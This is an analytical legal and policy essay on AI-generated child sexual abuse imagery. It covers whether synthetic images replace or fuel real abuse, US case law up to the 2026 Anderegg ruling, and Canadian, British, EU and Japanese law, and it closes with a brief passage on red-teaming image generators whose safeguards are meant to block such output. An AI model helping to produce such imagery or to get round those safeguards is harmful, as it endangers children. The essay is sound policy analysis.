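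Synthetic images now come close to meeting the first condition. In 2024, IWF analysts surveyed one dark web forum and found that 90% of the AI images they assessed were realistic enough to be treated like photographs under British law. Videos have since become much more realistic, though scenes with several people are still less convincing.

Low price gives synthetic images only a limited advantage over photographs of abuse. Someone with a suitable computer can make synthetic images for almost nothing, but offenders also exchange photographs for free. The IWF reports that well-known makers of synthetic material on the dark web generally share it for praise instead of openly selling it. One had received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum. Sellers are more common on ordinary websites, where synthetic images could in principle take customers from people who sell photographs. But the images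 they sell are not always wholly synthetic. A British man convicted in 2024 had sold sexual images that he made from everyday photographs of real children.

Producers clearly face less risk with synthetic images, because a person running a model needs no access to a child, who might tell someone. The risk to viewers depends on the law. In Britain they commit an offence with either kind of image, so switching to synthetic images offers them little legal protection, although making images offline may reduce their chance of getting caught. Viewers have a stronger incentive to switch where wholly synthetic images are legal to possess.

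The most doubtful condition is that viewers will accept synthetic material in place of photographs. The IWF often finds the two posted together. Much of the demand is for particular real children, and images of invented children cannot satisfy that demand. Some forum members praise synthetic material because it involves no real children, and a few of them may have given up photographs.

Offenders also use photographs of abuse to make synthetic images. They share collections of CSAM so that others can train models, and Davy found forum members asking for more of it to practise with. Offenders also use AI to sharpen old, blurry recordings, which the IWF says makes those recordings more desirable. Synthetic images and photographs are therefore partly complements, so cheaper synthetic images could increase demand for photographs. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that trade in synthetic images may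 increase demand for real abuse, though they cite no measurement of the effect.

If demand for photographs fell, abusers who film for themselves would have no new reason to stop. Neither would extortionists who demand money, because they want images to threaten victims with and don't care whether anyone would buy them. Replacing photographs with synthetic images could reduce abuse only where the abuser is motivated at least partly by an audience or payment, and it isn't clear what share of abuse that is.

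Hotline totals cannot show whether AI-generated images have begun to replace photographs. If every AI-generated still that the IWF found in 2025 had replaced one photograph, the number of photographs would have fallen by about 1%, far too little to notice amid yearly changes in what analysts find. The totals also measure circulation, and old photographs can circulate for decades after the abuse has stopped.

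A better test of whether synthetic images are replacing photographs of abuse would count only photographs that no hotline had seen before and, where possible, establish when the abuse took place. A sustained fall in photographs of recent abuse would be the first real sign of replacement, provided that reporting and detection had not changed. But analysts who cannot tell a synthetic image from a photograph will count it as a new photograph, so the test will become less reliable as synthetic images become more realistic.

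## How United States law treats images with no real child

United States law on sexual images of children depends mainly on whether anyone used a real child to make the picture. The government can ban a picture made with a real child everywhere, including in its owner's home, but it can generally ban one made without a real child only if the picture is obscene. Judges have heard both the substitution and escalation arguments, but the law on wholly synthetic images rests on neither. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that a man has a constitutional right to keep even obscene synthetic images at home. The opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full, applies a line of Supreme Court cases that began in 1969.

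### From private obscenity to images of real children

Obscenity is sexual material so offensive that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, does not cover it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films at home. Georgia had claimed a right to protect his mind from the effects of obscenity, but the Court said that a state has no business telling people what to read or watch alone at home.

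The right does not cover buying obscene material, and later decisions let the government stop people from importing it or carrying it across state lines, even for private use. The Court also said in a footnote that compelling reasons might override the right for some kinds of material.

Courts still use the obscenity test from *Miller v. California* (1973). The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex. The work must also show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Juries apply local standards to prurience and offensiveness but not to value (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*), so the same picture could be obscene in one town and lawful in another.

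In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court put sexual images of children in a separate category. New York had banned the promotion of sexual performances by children under 16, but its highest court struck down the law because it covered work that was not obscene. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that protecting children from sexual exploitation was an interest "of surpassing importance", that a film permanently recorded the abuse and hurt the child again as it circulated, and that sales gave people a financial motive to make more. It also thought such material had almost no value. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added in a concurrence that New York did not have to exempt even work with serious value, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *New York v. Ferber*.

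*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) applied this reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four photographs in Osborne's house, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The Court disagreed because Ohio was trying to "destroy a market for the exploitative use of children", not to control his thoughts. It thought it reasonable to expect that punishing viewers would reduce production. It also mentioned evidence that abusers use such pictures to seduce other children.

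These cases explain why it matters whether the picture shows a real child. Under *Stanley*, the government cannot punish someone for having private material on the ground that it might affect his mind. *Ferber* and *Osborne* supplied reasons that do not depend on the viewer's mind: someone abused a child to make the picture, its circulation hurts that child, and demand for it encourages more abuse. None of these directly applies to a picture of a child who does not exist. The main reason left is that viewing the picture might make the viewer more dangerous, which is close to the reasoning *Stanley* ruled out. Preventing grooming is a separate reason that still applies, since an abuser can show a child a synthetic picture as easily as a photograph.

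### The four arguments of 2002

In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if the image was not obscene and no child was involved. Several appeals courts upheld the law and one struck it down (Malamuth and Huppin, 2017). The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a case brought by a trade association for the adult entertainment industry. The government could not defend the ban as an obscenity law, because it covered images that were not obscene. Nor could it rely on *Ferber*, because they could be made without a child. The Court also rejected the government's four other arguments.

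The first argument was about grooming. *Reno v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Justice Department's petition in the case, says Congress had found that abusers use such pictures to persuade reluctant children, and that computer-generated ones could work just as well. The Court answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because it may reach children. This leaves room for a narrower law against showing the pictures to a child, and one of the charges against Anderegg is for doing that.

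The government also made the escalation argument, that virtual images whet paedophiles' appetites and encourage them to abuse children. The Court replied that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not a sufficient reason to ban speech. It also said the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and any resulting abuse, and that a ban would need "a significantly stronger, more direct connection".

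That ruling concerned the burden of proof, and the Court did not find that virtual images are harmless. It is unclear whether even good research could meet its standard, since the Court also said that the government cannot ban speech just because it increases the chance of a crime "at some indefinite future time". Suppose, using the invented figures from the earlier example, that a well-designed study found that synthetic images raised new users' risk of a contact offence from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. Despite this sixfold increase, 994 in every 1,000 users would still not offend that year. A judge could accept that the connection was real and still find it too indirect to justify a ban.

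The government argued that it could not eliminate the trade in real abuse images without banning virtual ones. The Court called this implausible and offered a version of the substitution hypothesis. If virtual images were indistinguishable from real ones, they would drive the real ones from the market, because few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing children "if fictional, computerized images would suffice".

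The Court gave no data for this prediction. It assumed that people who make abuse images do it for customers, and that the customers don't care whether the child is real. Both assumptions look doubtful for much of the trade. But the Court didn't need its prediction to be right to reject the government's argument, so advocates of substitution shouldn't cite the passage as evidence that substitution happens.

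Finally, the government argued that if real and virtual images looked alike, defendants could claim that real ones were virtual, and prosecutors would struggle to prove otherwise. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that if technology ever made it impossible to enforce the law against images of real abuse, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful speech. O'Connor, who dissented in part, also warned that computers would soon make enforcement all but impossible.

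Liu, in a law review article, argues that the Court should have recognised the prevention of indirect harm to children as a compelling interest. A court that accepted this argument would still have to ask whether virtual images cause such harm and whether a ban would prevent it, and the evidence on both questions is weak.

### What Congress did next

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. A Senate report, quoted by Hall and Carpenter, said the bill was "not designed to challenge that decision in any way". Under the approach the report described, prosecutors could use the child pornography statutes against a picture virtually indistinguishable from one of a real minor, but the defendant would have a complete defence if he could show that nobody had used an actual minor to make it. This eased the problem of proof by moving much of the burden to the defendant.

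The Act also created an obscenity offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It covers obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings and computer-generated pictures, even when the minor does not exist. One part punishes producing, distributing or receiving such an image, and another punishes possessing it. Prosecutors use this law when they know that an image is wholly synthetic.

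The Senate report relied on the assumption that making a wholly virtual image would remain prohibitively expensive "for the foreseeable future", so nearly all the material would still show real children. This assumption held for about 20 years but no longer does.

The report also found that child pornography is a by-product of abuse rather than the main reason people abuse children. If so, demand affects abuse less than both sides of the 2002 argument assumed. *Osborne*'s market argument would be much weaker, but its point about the harm of keeping a record of a child's abuse would be unaffected.

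### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Police traced the user's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home. Prosecutors say he had made hundreds of such images with a model installed on his laptop. They concede that the images in the charges do not show a real child.

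The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) lists four counts: producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing at least one. The trial judge dismissed the possession count in February 2025. The government appealed, and three appeals judges unanimously upheld the dismissal on August 25, 2026. The other three counts remain.

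The law treats AI-generated images differently from images of real children. When the Justice Department announced the case in 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM", which reasonably describes the images. But prosecutors brought the possession charge under the obscenity statute, and obscenity was the one category in which the Supreme Court had already protected possession at home.

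The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley*. It argued that section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, and that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the model from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They thought the requirement served to give Congress power to legislate and had little to do with what made the conduct wrong. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscenity involving adults, but the judges found that the decision had depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

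The government then argued that compelling reasons justified an exception, repeating the main arguments from 2002: offenders could use the images for grooming, the images might make sex with children seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and realistic fakes made real cases harder to prove. It added that police might waste time searching for children who do not exist. The judges held that the Supreme Court had already rejected these justifications and that a lower court could not reconsider them, however much the technology had changed.

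This is the most debatable step in the opinion. The 1996 law covered images that were not obscene, while the possession charge against Anderegg covers only obscene ones. The Court's 2002 answers about grooming and proof relied on the images being lawful speech. Obscene images are not lawful speech once they leave the home, so those answers fit Anderegg's case less well than the opinion suggests. The judges had a partial reply in *Stanley*, which protects a person's right to keep obscenity at home even though obscenity itself has no protection. The government still needed a compelling reason to override that right, and it had not offered a new one.

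The government had also offered no new evidence. The Supreme Court had left it room to show a stronger connection between virtual images and abuse. The judges compared the government's 2025 brief with the one it filed in the earlier case and found the same arguments. In the new brief, the government said that offenders "may" use such images for grooming but did not show how often they do. A 2024 bill in Congress would have created an expert commission to investigate how people use AI in these crimes, but it did not become law, according to NAAG.

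The judges also looked at the research themselves and reported in a footnote that it was "inconclusive". They contrasted the Sentencing Commission's 43.9% figure for aggravating conduct with the Commission's own earlier review of the research on causation. "Inconclusive" is a fair description, but it comes from what the judges called a "nonexhaustive perusal" of studies that no expert witness or lawyer had tested. The footnote contains no direct evidence about users of wholly synthetic images.

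The judges held the possession offence unconstitutional only "as applied" to Anderegg's facts, so prosecutors can still use it where the facts differ.

Two of the three judges, John Lee and Joshua Kolar, added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. They recalled the warnings of O'Connor and Thomas and wrote that, according to some experts, the day the two justices predicted may have come. The judges' evidence is thin. For the growing burden on police, they relied partly on congressional testimony from March 2024, when the latest annual count was about 4,700 AI-linked reports out of 36.2 million, or roughly one in 7,700.

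Their other point is more promising for the government. Researchers have found abuse photographs in the training data of an image model, so demand for synthetic images might create demand for photographs to train on. That would bring back the market reasoning in *Osborne*, which did not apply to the virtual images the Court considered in 2002. Davy's finding that forum members asked for CSAM to practise with gives this argument some support. But the government had not raised it, and the judges said the record was too thin to evaluate it. The argument would also be weaker against someone who used a general-purpose model as released and never sought photographs.

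Several commentators want the Supreme Court to address the issue. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that AI-generated material on this scale was unimaginable in 2002 and justifies reconsidering the Court's reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also says the Court needs to clarify the law. PACT, a child-protection group, makes the same request in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* and stresses that these models learn from existing images.

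By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that the government had asked for a rehearing or Supreme Court review. The usual 90-day deadline for a Supreme Court petition fell on November 23, though a justice can extend it and a request for rehearing would have delayed it.

### How little the ruling protects

Anyone who has synthetic images at home either made them or got them from someone else, and Section 1466A punishes producing and receiving obscene images as well as possessing them. Anderegg also asked the trial judge to dismiss the production count, and the judge refused. Someone who runs a model on his own computer possesses an image almost as soon as he makes it, so prosecutors can charge him with production. The possession ruling helps a defendant most when prosecutors can prove that he had an image but not how he got it.

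The appeals judges did not decide whether the Constitution allows the government to punish someone for making an image at home only for his own use. If a later court held that it does not, the protection would become much broader. For now, the ruling has created very little legal access, so comparing child abuse in the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) with abuse elsewhere would not be a useful test of the substitution hypothesis.

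The protection also appears to apply only inside the home. In *United States v. Yener*, decided in January 2026, a federal judge in Florida followed the trial judge's reasoning in Anderegg's case but reached the opposite result. Police had found Yener's phone on him at a diner, and there was more material in a storage unit. According to NAAG, the judge held that *Stanley* protects the privacy of the home and declined to treat a phone carried outside the home as equivalent to one.

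The Eighth Circuit, which covers several neighbouring states, has upheld section 1466A twice. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), Buie contested the same possession offence as Anderegg, but he brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written and not just its use against one person. The court rejected the challenge because the law was limited to obscene images. Section 1466A can survive a facial challenge even if some uses of it are unconstitutional, because it may still validly apply to possession outside the home.

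In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit reviewed a conviction for receiving three obscene cartoon images, which police had found on Seaton's computer. (The jury also convicted him of possessing images of real abuse, found among deleted files.) Seaton argued that the law was unconstitutional as applied to him because the cartoons showed no real child. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional.

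These rulings do not directly contradict the one in Anderegg's case, because neither was an as-applied challenge to a charge of possessing images at home. But their reasoning differs. The Eighth Circuit treated obscenity as enough to settle the matter, while the Seventh Circuit also considered where the man kept the images. If the Eighth Circuit upheld a charge like Anderegg's, the two courts would openly conflict, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case.

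Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review his conviction. They stress that nobody could mistake the cartoons for pictures of a real person, and argue that cartoons should not be treated like computer-generated or AI pornography. The case is poorly suited to settling the law on AI images, because the Court could accept both points without deciding the status of photorealistic images.

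### Why a real child's likeness changes the result

The law treats manipulated images of real children differently. The 1996 law had a separate provision on altered pictures of identifiable children. The Supreme Court did not rule on it in 2002 because nobody had challenged it, but observed that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*. Prosecutors can therefore use the child pornography statutes without having to prove obscenity.

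The reasoning in *Ferber* only partly fits these images. An altered holiday photograph does not record abuse, and nobody had to harm the child to take it. The concern about harm from circulation still applies, because other people can recognise the child. That justification is weakest when the maker shows the picture to nobody, although the child would still have reason to fear that it might get out.

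| Type of image | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of real abuse | Crime, obscene or not | Crime, under *Osborne* |
| Manipulated image of an identifiable child | Crime, obscene or not | Crime by statute; Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Crime under section 1466A | Protected in the Seventh Circuit; unsettled elsewhere |
| Wholly synthetic and not obscene | Protected, under the 2002 ruling | Protected, under the 2002 ruling |

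Police and companies often can't tell which legal category an image belongs in. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn writes that prosecutors and courts have to respect these distinctions but online platforms probably won't. She expects platforms to report computer-generated images along with photographs of real children, which leaves the people who receive the reports to sort them.

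The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, also protects only real people, so it does not cover a picture of a child who does not exist. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's verified request. The Act can help a girl whose classmates have passed around a fake nude of her.

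### State laws and pending bills

By July 2026, at least 30 states had amended their child pornography laws to expressly cover AI-generated material, according to NAAG. Most of these laws describe both how the image was made and how real it must look. Alabama's and Arkansas's laws cover images that are "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor, while California's covers images of what "appears to be" a person under 18. Texas also criminalizes using a child's image with the intent to train a model to produce CSAM, and Wyoming punishes people who develop AI systems designed for that purpose.

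A state law based on appearance alone would ban much of the same material as the federal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. Legislators can avoid that problem by requiring the image to be obscene. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* reported that California's bill did so, but noted that *Stanley* was still an obstacle to banning private possession. The decision in Anderegg's case has made that objection more pressing, and WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) describes the decision as creating a potential constitutional test for the Texas law. State courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but they must follow the Supreme Court cases on which it relied.

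The ENFORCE Act would make the consequences of a section 1466A conviction more like those for images of real children. It would add sex offender registration and mandatory supervision after release, remove the time limit for prosecution and make it harder for defendants to get bail. The Senate passed it in December 2025, but the House had not passed it as of August 2026. The bill would not settle what the Constitution allows the government to ban, because it deals only with consequences.

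The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, which was still in a House committee in July 2026, would go further by removing the defence that nobody used an actual minor to make the picture. Without that defence, a person could be convicted under the child pornography statutes for a realistic picture of an invented child even if the picture was not obscene. This change would come very close to the ban the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. The bill includes a clause to keep the rest of it in force if a court finds part of it unconstitutional.

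## How other legal systems justify prohibition

Canada's highest court upheld a ban that covers imaginary children fifteen months before the US Supreme Court considered similar evidence and demanded a stronger causal link between virtual images and abuse. Britain bans both realistic and cartoon-like images, and the European Union has started to regulate the software as well as the pictures. Japan long did not ban fictional depictions. Much of the difference comes from how each system handles uncertain evidence.

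### The Canadian standard of proof

John Robin Sharpe faced two counts of possessing child pornography, as Canadian law then called it, and two of possessing it for distribution or sale. He argued that the ban on possession violated his freedom of expression. Prosecutors conceded that the ban limited this freedom, so the courts had to decide whether the limit was reasonable and proportionate. The trial judge and the provincial appeal court sided with Sharpe, but the Supreme Court of Canada, in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), reversed them and sent the charges back for trial.

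The Court held that the ban covers imaginary people as well as real ones. The test is whether a reasonable observer would think the picture shows someone under 18 in explicit sexual activity, whatever its maker intended. Canadian law therefore covered wholly synthetic images two decades before image generators became common.

The trial judge had wanted scientific proof that possession harms children. The Court said this standard was too strict and that a "reasoned apprehension of harm" was enough. Parliament needs some evidence of a risk to children, which judges can supplement with experience and common sense, but it doesn't need to resolve the scientific dispute.

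Prosecutors offered five links between possession and harm, supported by evidence of widely varying strength. The Court found it clear that abusers use such pictures to groom children, and that children suffer when abusers photograph them. It admitted that the scientific evidence that the material makes abuse seem normal, an effect called cognitive distortion, was "not strong", but accepted the link anyway. It treated the help possession charges give police investigations as a useful side effect.

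The remaining link was incitement, which required the Court to address the substitution hypothesis. Some studies connected highly erotic child pornography with offending, while others suggested that pornography might reduce offending by providing substitute satisfaction. The trial judge had concluded that he could not say the net effect was to increase harm. The Court called this conclusion tenuous because nobody had shown whether the two effects balanced. For the Court, it was enough that the material might incite "certain individuals" to offend.

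A ban can pass this test if the material makes some people more dangerous, even if it reduces abuse overall. In the version of the earlier invented example with 10,000 new users, synthetic images prevent a net 50 offences a year but still incite offences among the new users, so a ban would meet the Canadian test. The Court answered that judges can't hold Parliament to a higher standard of proof than the subject allows. That is a defensible way to decide who bears the risk of a mistake, but it means that *Sharpe* is not evidence against substitution.

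Three of the nine judges would have upheld the ban without exceptions. In their view, the pictures violate children's dignity and equality just by existing, even if the child is imaginary and nobody else sees them. They accepted that nobody can measure this "attitudinal harm". Studies of offending could neither support nor refute their argument.

### Private works and image generators

The other six judges thought the law went too far in two situations, and they read exceptions into it. One covers writing or pictures that a person creates and keeps alone, purely for personal use. The other covers private recordings of lawful sexual activity that the owner made or appears in, such as a teenage couple's photographs of themselves. Both exceptions apply to making the material as well as possessing it, but neither applies if the person intends to do more than keep it privately.

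The Court intended the first exception to cover diaries and drawings. Nobody exploits a child to make them, and the Court did not expect people's attitudes to change much from putting their own ideas on paper.

This reasoning fits image generators poorly. A user can type a few words and get a detailed picture that he could not have drawn and may not have fully imagined, then ask for more extreme versions. Other people built the model, possibly with photographs of abuse in its training data. A judge could reasonably decide that the user did not create the picture "alone". A defence lawyer could answer that people who draw on a computer also rely on software that others wrote.

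According to Childlight, Canada's Criminal Code has no specific ban on AI-generated CSAM, and the exception for personal use remains. If that exception covers generated images, someone who makes wholly synthetic images only for themselves has more legal protection in Canada than in the American Seventh Circuit, where the ruling on possession left the production charge in place.

Recent Canadian cases don't resolve this. In *R. c. Larouche* (2023), heard by the Cour du Québec, a man pleaded guilty to possessing more than 545,000 files, sharing some of them and producing more than 86,000 with deepfake technology. He told an assessor that he felt his crime had no victims, but later acknowledged to the judge that the children in the files he had altered were real victims. He received more than three years for the deepfakes and another four and a half for possession, according to Global News.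 The judge believed it was the first Canadian case of its kind.

A 2025 Alberta case is closer to the substitution debate. NCPAC's *R v Hijazi, 2025 ABCJ 41* summarises the sentencing of a young offender with no criminal record who had 4,088 images, nearly all of them computer-generated, including anime. The judge called the conduct grave but said that it involved less harm than material made by abusing real children, and that the sentence should be lower. The judge imposed a conditional sentence of two years less a day under strict house arrest, followed by three years of probation. If other judges follow this approach, whether an image is real will affect the sentence, even though it makes no difference to guilt.

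Canadian judges have also applied the ban's reasoning to audio. An appeal court saw no principled reason to treat explicit audio about children who may not exist differently from pictures of imaginary children, in a passage reproduced in the Revue de droit criminel (2024).

A better test may come from Nova Scotia, where police charged a Halifax man in early 2026 with creating AI images. They said the evidence so far did not suggest that he had used or harmed real children (Halifax Regional Police, *Police charge man in child pornography investigation*, 2026). But the original tip was that someone was also sharing the material, and proof of sharing would rule out the private-use exception.

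### British law on images

Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and, since a 1994 amendment, "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Prosecutors don't have to show that the child exists. Making or distributing either kind of image carries up to ten years in prison, and simple possession carries up to five under a separate Act.

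The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers "prohibited images", which include drawings, cartoons and computer graphics that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The image must be pornographic, must show specified sexual content involving a child, and must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. Possession carries up to three years in prison. The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 82 AI-generated images of this kind in 2025, about 1% of its AI-generated total, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

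The case of Hugh Nelson showed that a cartoon-like picture can fall into the more serious category. Nelson sold sexual images based on everyday photographs of real children. *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* (Rackham, 2025), a College of Policing article, explains that his customers were mostly the children's relatives, family friends and neighbours. The images did not look realistic enough to be pseudo-photographs, but the 1978 Act also covers a tracing or other image derived from a photograph. Prosecutors could therefore treat them as indecent photographs if files or chat messages linked them to a real picture.

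Investigators could link 1,807 images that Nelson had made to source photographs. Another 1,391 on his devices remained prohibited images because nobody could trace a source. Two similar pictures could therefore lead to different charges, depending on whether police had found a record of each one's source.

Rackham says Nelson was jailed for over 20 years in October 2024. Press reports at the time gave a prison term of 18 years, so the longer figure probably includes supervision after release. Nelson had also admitted encouraging the rape of children, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a court would impose for images alone. A guilty plea in a trial court does not bind other judges, although Rackham calls the outcome case law.

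The American constitutional framework that protected Anderegg has no real counterpart in the UK, according to a British forensic specialist in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows proportionate limits to prevent crime or to protect morals or other people's rights. British judges also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

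Officials sometimes claim more than the studies of users establish. Rackham writes that AI-generated CSAM is "proven" to increase addiction to such content, and a National Crime Agency official told the IWF that it "fuels and escalates offending". British law doesn't depend on either claim, since it defines illegal images by what they look like or where they came from.

### The British offence for tools

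Fine-tuned models presented a different problem, because a file that can generate abuse images is not itself an image. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence can cover a small add-on file or a website as well as a complete model. The images can be photographs, pseudo-photographs or prohibited images, and the maximum sentence is five years.

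A person has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the item was a prohibited image generator. They also have a defence if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Internet providers are protected when they merely transmit data, or when they unknowingly host a generator and remove it promptly once they find out. If a company commits the offence with the consent of a director or manager, that person is also guilty.

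The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence is for people who optimise models to produce CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. It points to models trained on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. This justification is strong because it doesn't depend on what users do next. But it doesn't cover every tool within the offence, since someone could adapt a model to draw invented children without using any abuse images.

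Passing the Act did not bring this offence into force. Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, gave 29 June as the date the Act would take effect, and YJLC gave the same date for the offence of possessing such models. But in late July the official legislation website still listed section 72 as prospective, with no start date. Unless ministers have since set a date, prosecutors can't yet use the offence.

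### The European Union

A 2011 EU directive on what member states' criminal law must contain defines child pornography to include realistic images of children who do not exist. But each country can decide whether to punish someone who produces such images and keeps them solely for private use. This option applies only if the person used no pornographic material depicting real children to make them and there is no risk that the images will spread.

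This resembles the Canadian exception, with a condition that matters more now than it did in 2011. If training a model counts as part of producing its images, anyone using a model trained on abuse photographs would not qualify, even though they may have no way of knowing what was in the training data. If only the user's own actions count, many people who run a general-purpose model could qualify if their country has adopted the option.

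On 22 June 2026, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a directive to replace the 2011 rules. Member states would have to criminalise designing, adapting, distributing and supplying AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026). The deal also extends the time limits for prosecuting abuse, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* noted that Parliament and the Council still had to approve the deal formally. Countries normally get about two years to put a directive into national law, so even quick approval would have left most of them with laws based on the 2011 rules in December 2026.

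Change has come faster through the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, because it applies directly in every member state. On 8 July 2026, EU legislators adopted an amendment banning AI systems that generate CSAM or fake intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS (2026), a Slovenian regulator. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban on intimate images covers only identifiable people. Cooley, a law firm, lists no such limit for CSAM, so that ban appears to cover wholly synthetic images.

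The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) says the ban on selling these systems also covers those not designed for abuse, if companies put them on the market without reasonable safety measures. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the test as whether prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. A developer of a general-purpose image model could therefore break EU law without intending anyone to make CSAM, whereas the British offence requires that someone made or adapted the tool for that use. The AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, apply to banned practices.

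EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the new bans were meant to address real harms but were rushed through the wrong procedure, because the Act already had a process for reviewing its list. It also objects that companies in the EU can still export banned systems. Neither objection implies that the systems are harmless.

### Japan's narrower law

Japan's 1999 law on child pornography protects real children. Legislators criminalized private possession only in 2014, and they left out manga, anime and computer graphics of invented children after artists and publishers objected. In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of a real girl, so a manipulated image of a real child can count as child pornography.

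A separate obscenity law restricts the distribution of explicit material, including drawings, but doesn't punish possession. This is close to the American position after Anderegg's case. Under both, harm to a real child is grounds for banning possession even at home, but moral offence is grounds only for limiting distribution.

### Which grounds depend on the evidence about offending

Most countries rely on several justifications at once, but only some of these would weaken if researchers showed that synthetic images reduce abuse.

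| Ground for prohibition | Example | Does it cover wholly synthetic images? | Does it depend on whether images change users' offending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the child shown | Nelson's images; Japan's 1999 law | No | No |
| Risk that users will offend | Distortion and incitement in *Sharpe* | Yes | Yes |
| Use in grooming | *Sharpe* | Yes | No, but it depends on how offenders use the images |
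| Difficulty of proving that a child is real | Supported by the British pseudo-photograph rule | Only realistic ones | No |
| Moral offence or dignity | British prohibited images; the *Sharpe* minority | Yes | No |

The difficulty of proving whether an image shows a real child has become a much stronger reason for prohibition as synthetic images have become more realistic. The US Supreme Court objected in 2002 that this reasoning bans one kind of image because another is harmful, and that objection still applies. But the alternative Congress chose in 2003, a defence for people who can prove that no real child was used, works reasonably well only for someone who made the image and kept the records. Someone who downloaded it usually can't know whether a real child was used. A general ban on realistic images avoids this difficulty, but the problem of proof doesn't justify banning cartoons.

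Moral offence can justify banning cartoons, but it is the hardest ground to limit. Plenty of serious fiction describes child abuse, and a rule against disgusting material depends heavily on the taste of whoever applies it. The minority in *Sharpe* argued that Parliament may make moral judgments and that this kind of expression has little value. That argument is more convincing for pornography than for art, and it doesn't justify punishing someone for a drawing that nobody else will see.

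The *Sharpe* majority dealt with overbreadth mainly by reading the law narrowly. Under its reading, family photographs of children in the bath are legal, and so are novels such as *Lolita*, which describe abuse without encouraging it. The Court also read the artistic defence broadly enough to protect even crude work. Parliament tightened the defence in 2005, so a work must now serve a legitimate purpose, such as art or science, without posing an undue risk of harm to minors. An artist relying on this defence has to guess how a court will judge a risk that researchers can't measure. The Court acknowledged that fear of prosecution might deter some lawful expression but thought the loss to expression was small for most of the material the law covers.

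Offences for tools raise a similar problem because the same model can have lawful and unlawful uses. Suppose someone adapts a model to make adult pornography and it turns out to produce CSAM as well. Under the British Act, his liability should depend on what he adapted it for, but prosecutors may have to infer that from the training files and what he told other people. The government's assurance to developers is not part of the Act. Researchers who adapt a model to test whether it can produce CSAM also risk prosecution unless they have a defence, such as crime prevention, or permission under the UK's separate authorised testing scheme.

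## Testing safeguards when eliciting the output is a crime

Developers usually test a safeguard by red teaming, in which staff or contractors act as malicious users and try to get the forbidden output. Testers who get a chatbot to write malware can generally keep the result and study it, but getting an image generator to produce CSAM may be a serious crime, even as a test.

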